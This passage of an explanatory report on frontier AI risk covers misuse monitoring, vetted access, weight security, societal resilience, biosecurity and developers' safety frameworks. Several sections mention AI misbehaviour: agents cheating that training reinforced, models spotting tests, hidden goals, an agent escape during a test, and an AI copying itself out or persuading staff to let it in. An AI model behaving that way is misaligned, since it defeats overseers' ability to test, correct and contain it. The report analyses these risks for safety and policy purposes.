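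Monitoring ended these campaigns, but only after serious damage. In one break-in, the criminals went from first access to stealing data in bulk in just hours. A biological attack would leave more time, because making a pathogen takes weeks or months of laboratory work, so the authorities could act on a warning before the attacker had finished. Closing the account would not be enough, since the attacker would keep whatever advice the model had already given.

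Attackers are harder to identify in biology, though. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that worried it in 30 days of activity. The people in the five cases Anthropic published were working scientists, some of whom had got around its regional restrictions or disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and shut it down, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz). If it was legitimate, the scientists lost the model for a whole project rather than a single question.

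Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. This may mean the stronger filters on those models work, but the models had also been available for less time, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed.

### Access for vetted users

Developers can spare experts most of these refusals by checking who they are. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April, called Project Glasswing, was an early example. In October 2026, the company expanded a second programme for security professionals, which now has three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cybersecurity work, while approved teams get its most capable models with fewer blocks. A similar programme gives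 life scientists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters.

OpenAI took the same approach with Astra, which had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, a capability threshold at which developers require stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided to release the model broadly but to let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

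Removing the public filter for vetted users helps most when the filter is broad, because a broad filter blocks more legitimate users. Suppose 90% of the biologists in the earlier example pass the check and get an unfiltered model, but so does one of the 10 attackers. With the broad filter, vetting frees 90,000 biologists and saves $90 million, which is worthwhile unless the admitted attacker has more than about a 1 in 110,000 chance of killing a million people. With the narrow filter, vetting frees only 900 biologists and saves $900,000, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 10 million.

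Vetted access has two weaknesses. A criminal who steals an approved laboratory's access key also gets the looser filters, and the three weeks of attacks with a stolen key show how long that might last. Someone who works at a real institution may also intend harm, as the cases of the working scientists suggest. Developers can reduce both problems by monitoring approved accounts more closely and by loosening filters only for the work each team does. Small laboratories, and those in countries where these companies do not offer their models, may never get access.

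### Secret weaknesses in encryption

Some abilities are so sensitive that even vetted users may have to wait for access. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both openly.

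The next discoveries were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped each company find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of new standards that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years early.

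Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees that companies should be careful about what they disclose. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The National Security Agency, the US government's code-breaking agency, disputes reports that it asked the companies to pause this research (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

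Goldwasser's argument is strong because defenders can replace a weak code. Discovering a weakness early gives them both a reason to replace the code quickly and more time to do so. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is already choosing and adopting new ones.

Her argument is weaker for data that spies have already copied, which they could decrypt later whatever defenders do now. It also doesn't carry over easily to biology, because defenders can't protect human bodies as quickly as they can update a web server. The open testing she wants may also become harder, because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on common codes. Academic cryptographers develop such attacks as part of their work, so they will need the kind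 of vetted access that security teams already have.

### What passing a test can establish

Filters and access limits don't address loss of control. Developers try to prevent it with alignment training, which rewards behaviour they want and discourages behaviour they don't. This works on behaviour they can see and judge correctly, but it can reinforce bad behaviour they miss or misjudge, as OpenAI accidentally did with its agents' cheating.

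Tests before release can show that bad behaviour is uncommon in the situations tested. If a model never tries to sabotage its developer in 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it will try this in fewer than one in 1,000 similar tasks. A company whose agents perform a million such tasks a day could still face up to 1,000 attempts a day. That limit holds only if the tests resemble real work and the model does not recognise them as tests.

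Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its models' own actions to be low but not negligible. Its *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models, partly on the incentives that training gives a model, and partly on alignment tests, which found no dangerous, coherent goals. Experience with earlier models will be less useful as evidence if the next model is very different.

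A more capable successor may behave differently from the older model. It can attempt things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's good behaviour may only reflect a lack of skill. Its training may also have rewarded something new, and it will probably be better at spotting tests. Even models from one company can differ a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, and that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Those tests were still valuable, since a rival may look for problems the developer has overlooked.

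Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could one day provide evidence of safety that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's newest filter already uses a formula to detect dangerous conversations from a model's internal activity. But researchers built that formula from many conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, and nobody has a comparable collection of models known to be secretly working against their developers. Researchers can train models to have hidden goals and practise finding them, but a goal that arises by accident in a stronger model might produce different internal activity.

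### Protecting the model from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) escapes the filters, monitoring and access checks, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic can't cancel the stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen access key. How urgent it is to prevent such a theft depends on how good the other safeguards are and on what the thief would do with the model.

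Suppose an unprotected model carries 100 units of misuse risk and safeguards reduce that to 10. If there is a 20% chance of a theft that restores the full 100, the average risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Halving the chance of theft lowers the average to 19, while improving the safeguards enough to cut the remaining risk from 10 to 5 lowers it only to 24. But the thief might be a government that keeps the model to itself and raises the risk only to 20. The average is then 12. Halving the chance of theft lowers it to 11, while the same improvement to the safeguards lowers it to 8.

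Better security should therefore come first for models whose theft would give many people a dangerous new ability. It matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Security also makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of the company, which filtering customers' questions would not prevent. It does not prevent distillation, which requires only access to the model's answers. Security has little effect on users, because it mostly slows down the work of the company's own staff.

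### Which safeguards give the best value?

Securing model weights and monitoring accounts sacrifice the least benefit relative to the risk they remove, because they interfere with almost no users' work. However, monitoring requires the company to examine some private conversations, and the company can end a legitimate project by mistake.

Narrow filters come next. They now cost little to run, and in the worked example their benefits would exceed their costs even if very few attackers were capable of causing a disaster. Broad filters cost about 100 times as much for each attacker stopped. They make sense as a temporary measure when the alternative is to hold back the whole model, as Anthropic argued for Fable 5, and vetted access restores much of the use that professionals lose. Refusing questions that open-weight models answer just as well provides the least benefit for its cost.

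This ranking is fairly reliable on what users lose but much less reliable on how much risk each measure removes. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter, it reported that the new version still generally caught harmful questions, but it gave no rate. No developer can know how many would-be attackers gave up or moved to another model because of a refusal. The uncertainty is even greater for loss of control. Alignment training and testing take almost nothing from users and often improve the product, so they are worth doing even if they remove little risk. However, good test results are a poor reason to give a much stronger successor more freedom.

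## Can society be made harder to harm?

A developer's filters don't protect anyone from a stolen or open-weight model. Another approach, called societal resilience, is to help hospitals, power grids and whole populations withstand an attack or accident, whichever AI system causes it. Some researchers think this should be the main defence.

### Why put the defences outside the model?

The best-known case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people still in charge. They also think a model usually lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. For example, a model asked to write a friendly, persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or from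 a criminal who wants an office worker's password. But the worker's email provider can filter out suspicious messages, and the browser can block a malicious website.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They consider nonproliferation nearly impossible to enforce because so many people know how to build capable models. Also, once a model leaks, a country that relied on secrecy has little else to protect it.

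Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like those of Jones and Bostrom because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast proves right. Early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers meet that test, but promoting open-weight models does not, since they admit it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would promote such models cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

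Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart opinions about AI on two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the laws, habits and organisations that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first, while people who want to shield existing professions from AI score high only on the second. The researchers want more work from people who score high on both, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to do some of it. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and alignment only one part of what is needed.

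They offer no figures for this neglect, and governments already spend large sums on cybersecurity and public health. The claim is more convincing for targets such as schools, small hospitals and local government offices, which often have nobody to defend them against a skilled hacker.

The case for resilience also doesn't depend on AI progressing slowly. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new ability at once, without the reorganisation that a company needs. They estimate that open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a model gives defenders only a few months.

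### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom proposed a broader version of this idea, which he called differential technological development, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Even if nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, governments and researchers may be able to delay it and speed up whatever protects against it. For example, if cheap virus design arrives five years before fast vaccines, people are exposed for five years, but they may avoid that exposure if the vaccines come first.

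Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three ways for one technology to reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, as vaccines do for viruses. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. For example, a chemist might use a specialised drug-design model that can't write computer exploits. This approach requires predicting which technologies will be dangerous, which is hard to do early, when changing course is still easy.

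Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* responds to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general and mostly expect competition to control the dangers. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, air filters and vaccines. He wants these defences to work without putting one authority in control of everyone, since a government powerful enough to stop every terrorist could itself become a danger. In a 2025 follow-up, he also suggested building the means to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

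General-purpose AI is a hard case for all three proposals because one model can both attack and defend. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Its successor Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not trained it to do this, and attributes the jump to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Nobody could have sped up the model's defensive skills while holding back its offensive ones. A developer can still choose who gets the model first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to defenders.

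### Proving that software is safe

Programmers often search for flaws by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing can't show that no bugs remain, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input covered. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers use to build other software.

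The project converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude had to prove about the compiled code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them because, as Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025), a small, separately verified program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes.

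The guarantee is much narrower than "this software is secure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V chips. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It could still give a wrong answer or show private data to the wrong person. Most servers use x86 chips rather than RISC-V, but proofs are starting to cover x86 too. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

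Flaws can also exist in anything the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. Results quoted by jmason (2026) show no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. But there was a buffer overflow, which attackers commonly exploit, in the unverified software underneath it.

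Specifications can be wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a set of 161 problems used to test AI on verified programming and found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck is now writing the specification rather than proving that the code meets it. Memory safety is a good place to start because the requirement is nearly the same for every program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends beginning with widely used code of under 200,000 lines and planning how to get people to adopt the verified version.

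### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, which sells verification, presents proving software correct as a way to escape the race to patch each new flaw before attackers use it. But most of the world's software will stay unproved for years, so defenders will still have to patch flaws quickly. Anthropic notes that open-source maintainers now receive more security reports than before, and it considers their existing workload when deciding whom to contact.

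Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in such software, and maintainers can fix 400. After six months, 3,600 known flaws are still open. If an open-weight model with the same skill comes out then, attackers can use it to find the same flaws. Paying maintainers would help, as would AI that writes and tests fixes, but searching faster wouldn't.

A software fix protects only the people who install it. It can also make everyone else less safe for a while, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A phone may update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner. Anthropic's proofs help little with the scanner unless somebody replaces its software.

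### Screening DNA and watching for outbreaks

Defenders can act at each stage of a biological attack. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layers of defence before such abilities spread. No layer has to be perfect. If screening stopped half of all attacks, and quick detection and vaccines halved the deaths from the rest, expected deaths would fall by three quarters. The reduction would be smaller if the attackers who evaded screening were also the most skilled.

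Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This costs little, since free screening software exists and the main expense is staff time to review the orders it flags. But many companies screen badly. In an MIT test published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Improving the software therefore seems easier than getting suppliers to screen well, and a law requiring all of them to screen would probably do more good than another update.

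Screening doesn't prevent accidents at laboratories that are allowed to have the material. The Atlantic Council's *It’s not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious weakness and that AI is expanding this kind of research. Disease monitoring, clean air and fast vaccines protect against accidents and natural outbreaks as well as attacks, so they can be worth their cost even if no terrorist ever uses AI.

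Monitoring sewage for pathogens is relatively cheap. The US system cost roughly $125 million a year in the mid-2020s, so if a life is valued at $10 million, saving about 13 people a year would justify the cost. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was known to have been paralysed, and offered boosters to nearly a million children. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes two weeks earlier comes when the outbreak is about 25 times smaller. However, most sewage programmes look only for pathogens chosen in advance. Spotting an engineered virus may require sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more.

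Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, add attribution, which means tracing an attack to its source. People have less reason to attempt an attack that will probably fail and expose them. Deterrence is weaker against a group willing to die, and it doesn't apply to accidents.

### Cleaner air and faster vaccines

Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in Philadelphia classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, against about 54% in classrooms without. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home. In a 2022 experiment, a newer kind of lamp designed to be safe around people cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. A recent trial of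 ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes found only a small reduction in infections, and chance could explain the result on its main measure. The lamps' effect on a pandemic is therefore much less certain than their ability to kill germs.

Installing air-cleaning equipment in all US commercial buildings would cost about $97 billion, assuming $1 per square foot for about 97 billion square feet of floor space. If cleaner air prevented a tenth of the 1.1 million American deaths in a pandemic like Covid-19, it would save 110,000 lives, worth $1.1 trillion at $10 million each. The equipment would therefore pay for itself if the chance of such a pandemic during its lifetime were above about 9%. Including the benefit of fewer colds and less flu would lower that threshold, and including maintenance costs would raise it.

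The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was approved 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. Using a model, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a 100-day vaccine would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths from Covid-19. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its five-year plan. Charities that save a life for $5,000 would save 700,000 people with that money. The plan would match them on average if it had about an 8% chance of preventing 8.3 million deaths. It doesn't pay for all the factories and trials that the target requires, so the full cost is higher.

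Even a vaccine that arrives in 100 days may be too late if someone releases a virus in many cities at once. Until it arrived, masks and clean air would have to protect the people who keep food, water and power running.

### Can defenders keep up?

Attackers need to find only one weakness, so defenders have to protect everything. In software, defenders can partly make up for this by examining their own systems from the inside and protecting millions of computers with one patch. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free fuzzing tools have long found bugs at a scale no person could match, and have become mainly defensive. They concede that in the early days of the internet, teenagers could knock major websites offline. Defenders have fewer advantages in biology, because a virus can copy itself from a single release, whereas every vaccinated person needs a dose.

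Resilience also depends on institutions that adapt slowly. Parliaments must fund it, agencies must cooperate and thousands of businesses must take part. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this, and that restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. But they argue that nonproliferation would require even more from governments, because rules would have to tighten each time powerful AI became cheaper to build. Some resilience measures can also go ahead without an international treaty, such as a hospital securing its own computers.

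That reply is fair, but some defences are already falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. The 2025 essay had predicted that adoption would stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Early warnings may not reach the right people either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that the EU's rules on reporting AI incidents have important gaps.

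### What if the attacker is the AI itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. They expect companies to try out an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to notice if it misbehaves.

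The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, because it happened during a test and OpenAI was slow to notice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that keeping control of AI may require technical breakthroughs, and strong defences elsewhere wouldn't provide them.

Better defences would make an escape harder and less damaging. Agents as skilled as those in the Hugging Face attack need flaws to exploit, and verified software has fewer. But an AI far more capable than people could look for weaknesses that no specification covers, or persuade an employee to let it in. It might even have written some of the defences. Resilience can therefore reduce the danger from AI near today's level much more than the danger from superintelligence, which alignment and limits on development have to address.

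### With and without a slowdown

Suppose a country needs five years to secure its hospitals and power grids, working at an even pace, and AI able to cripple them becomes widely available in two. By then, 40% of them would be secure. If slower frontier development delayed that AI by a year, 60% would be secure. The share still exposed would fall from 60% to 40%, so an attack on all of them might do a third less damage. The delay would not reduce the damage if nobody had started securing them by then.

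A slowdown might also hold back defence, since stronger models would write better proofs and design better vaccines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns against slowing defensive abilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. This is a good objection to a slowdown that binds only careful developers. Defenders would lose less from a slowdown that held everyone back, because today's models can already find and fix more software flaws than maintainers have time to deal with, and making DNA suppliers screen their orders doesn't require a model.

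If frontier AI development doesn't slow, measures that work within months should come first. These include patching the most widely used software, DNA screening, backup systems that let a hospital run without its network, and stockpiles of good masks. Cleaner air and faster vaccines will take years regardless of the pace of AI, so waiting to see how fast it improves would only delay them.

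## How do developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

AI companies release new models every few months, and most leading companies decide on each release under a written policy, usually called a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

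### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A company first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or the company can't rule it out, it has to put stronger safeguards in place. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

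This approach lets a company choose its safeguards before it has a finished model that it is eager to sell. The company also doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the tests only have to show what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "critical" capability could open up new routes. *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards before deployment at the high level and during development at the critical level. The requirement for safeguards during development became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released.

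Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that could sabotage the organisation using it, and one for AI that automates research. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. For example, if better chips and methods normally multiply a model's effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

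| Company | Main thresholds | Who decides | Test for going ahead | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage, automated research | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Whether benefits justify the risks | It may argue that its own models add little risk, if its board and trust approve |
| OpenAI | High and critical levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | It may relax its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
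| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for misuse, and for AI that automates research or escapes control | An internal governance body | Whether a written safety case shows that the risk is acceptable | It notes that its security measures work fully only if the whole industry adopts them |

Anthropic's framework goes furthest in weighing benefits. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", mainly because continuing keeps it in a position to do useful things, such as providing beneficial uses of its models, showing that safety practices are workable, and informing the public about AI. But this argument isn't specific to any one model, so it could justify almost any release that kept Anthropic competitive. Anthropic also did not estimate the size of the costs or the benefits.

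All three companies make the release decision themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, finds that the framework's governance section is thin and that outsiders have little power to hold the company to account. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

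### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

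Anthropic argues in its new policy that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would determine the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

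Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it published another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped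 commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised the race.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But it admits in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before keeping it had put the company at any disadvantage. It could have kept a commitment to pause unless a rival reached the same threshold with weaker safeguards. The commitment it kept is much weaker, because it depends on clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Leads in AI last only months, and Anthropic will rarely have that evidence.

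*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. The new policy instead calls for measures such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical work on AI development. Anthropic also plans a separate framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

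### Two judgements about biological weapons

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this threshold. Anthropic's policy then requires filters, checks on users who get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

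The higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, made by teams that already have some money and expertise. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. This threshold is harder to judge because nobody can run a realistic trial. Researchers can ask beginners to grow a harmless virus, but they can't ask experts to build a new pandemic pathogen. Anthropic instead relies on laboratory-style tasks, comparisons with experts, and experts' impressions of how useful the model is.

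Anthropic also changed the definition in May. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. A model that replaced two missing virologists would count, but one that made an existing virologist ten times faster might not. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but doubts that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

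Other tests may also be misleading, because many rely on the assumption that a weapon-maker needs practical skills that people can learn only in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that this assumption may create a false sense of security. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

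The judgement about the higher threshold may have made little difference to the safeguards for the public. Anthropic reported that it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5. This is sensible, since a model just below a threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

A bigger problem is that the required safeguards may not be working. A framework that correctly identifies a dangerous model does little good if nobody checks that the model's filters are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a labelling mistake left Anthropic's biology filters off for eleven months for contractors who were rating its models. About 50,000 people were involved.

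### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Older industries often set a limit on risk itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious core damage, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. If all of the roughly 94 US reactors were at the first limit, serious core damage would happen about once every hundred years on average.

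Regulators want each equipment failure that would cause a catastrophe on an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then divided that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures to get the limit for each.

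Several researchers want similar limits for AI. Tegmark and three of his students have proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI before building it. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first nuclear test after the chance of igniting the atmosphere was estimated at slightly less than one in three million. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a more modest approach, in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions because they are easier to test.

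Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack that kills a million people. If 100 people a year would seriously attempt one, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. The 2025 trial with 153 beginners could not reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so no practical trial could show that a model meets this limit.

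Aircraft engineers can't directly confirm that a system fails only once in a billion hours, since that would take around 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Instead, they measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent backups and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. AI safeguards are much less independent. If refusal training, a filter and account monitoring each missed one attack in 100, and their failures were independent, one attack in a million would get through. But if one attack in 1,000 used a disguise that got past all three, about one in 1,000 would get through. Unlike metal fatigue, attacks are also deliberate, and attackers search for such disguises.

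Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows wide uncertainty about the chance of an attack with novel weapons, and Mowshowitz sets out the estimates. Each group capable of such an attack has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop a weapon, a 1–10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 5–20% chance per decade of using or accidentally releasing the result. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. With ten such groups, the chance of an attack is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic cites.

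That is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200,000 per year. The range runs from 200 times the nuclear guideline for a large release down to half of it, even though the attack could kill far more people than any reactor accident. An estimate this wide can't show whether AI meets such a limit.

Publishing the range is still better than a verbal rating. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, and Mowshowitz points out that the words have no strict definition, so another company could call the same evidence "medium" without being wrong. With numbers, outsiders can at least see which assumption to challenge. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the estimate of a 5–20% chance that a finished weapon would be used or released is much too low.

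### When similar models already exist

A developer may accept a high absolute risk because its own model adds little to it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, explains how to test such a claim about marginal risk. An analyst has to ask what an attacker could already do with search engines and other tools, how well existing defences work, and how much the new model changes the outcome. The paper found that most earlier misuse studies left out parts of this comparison.

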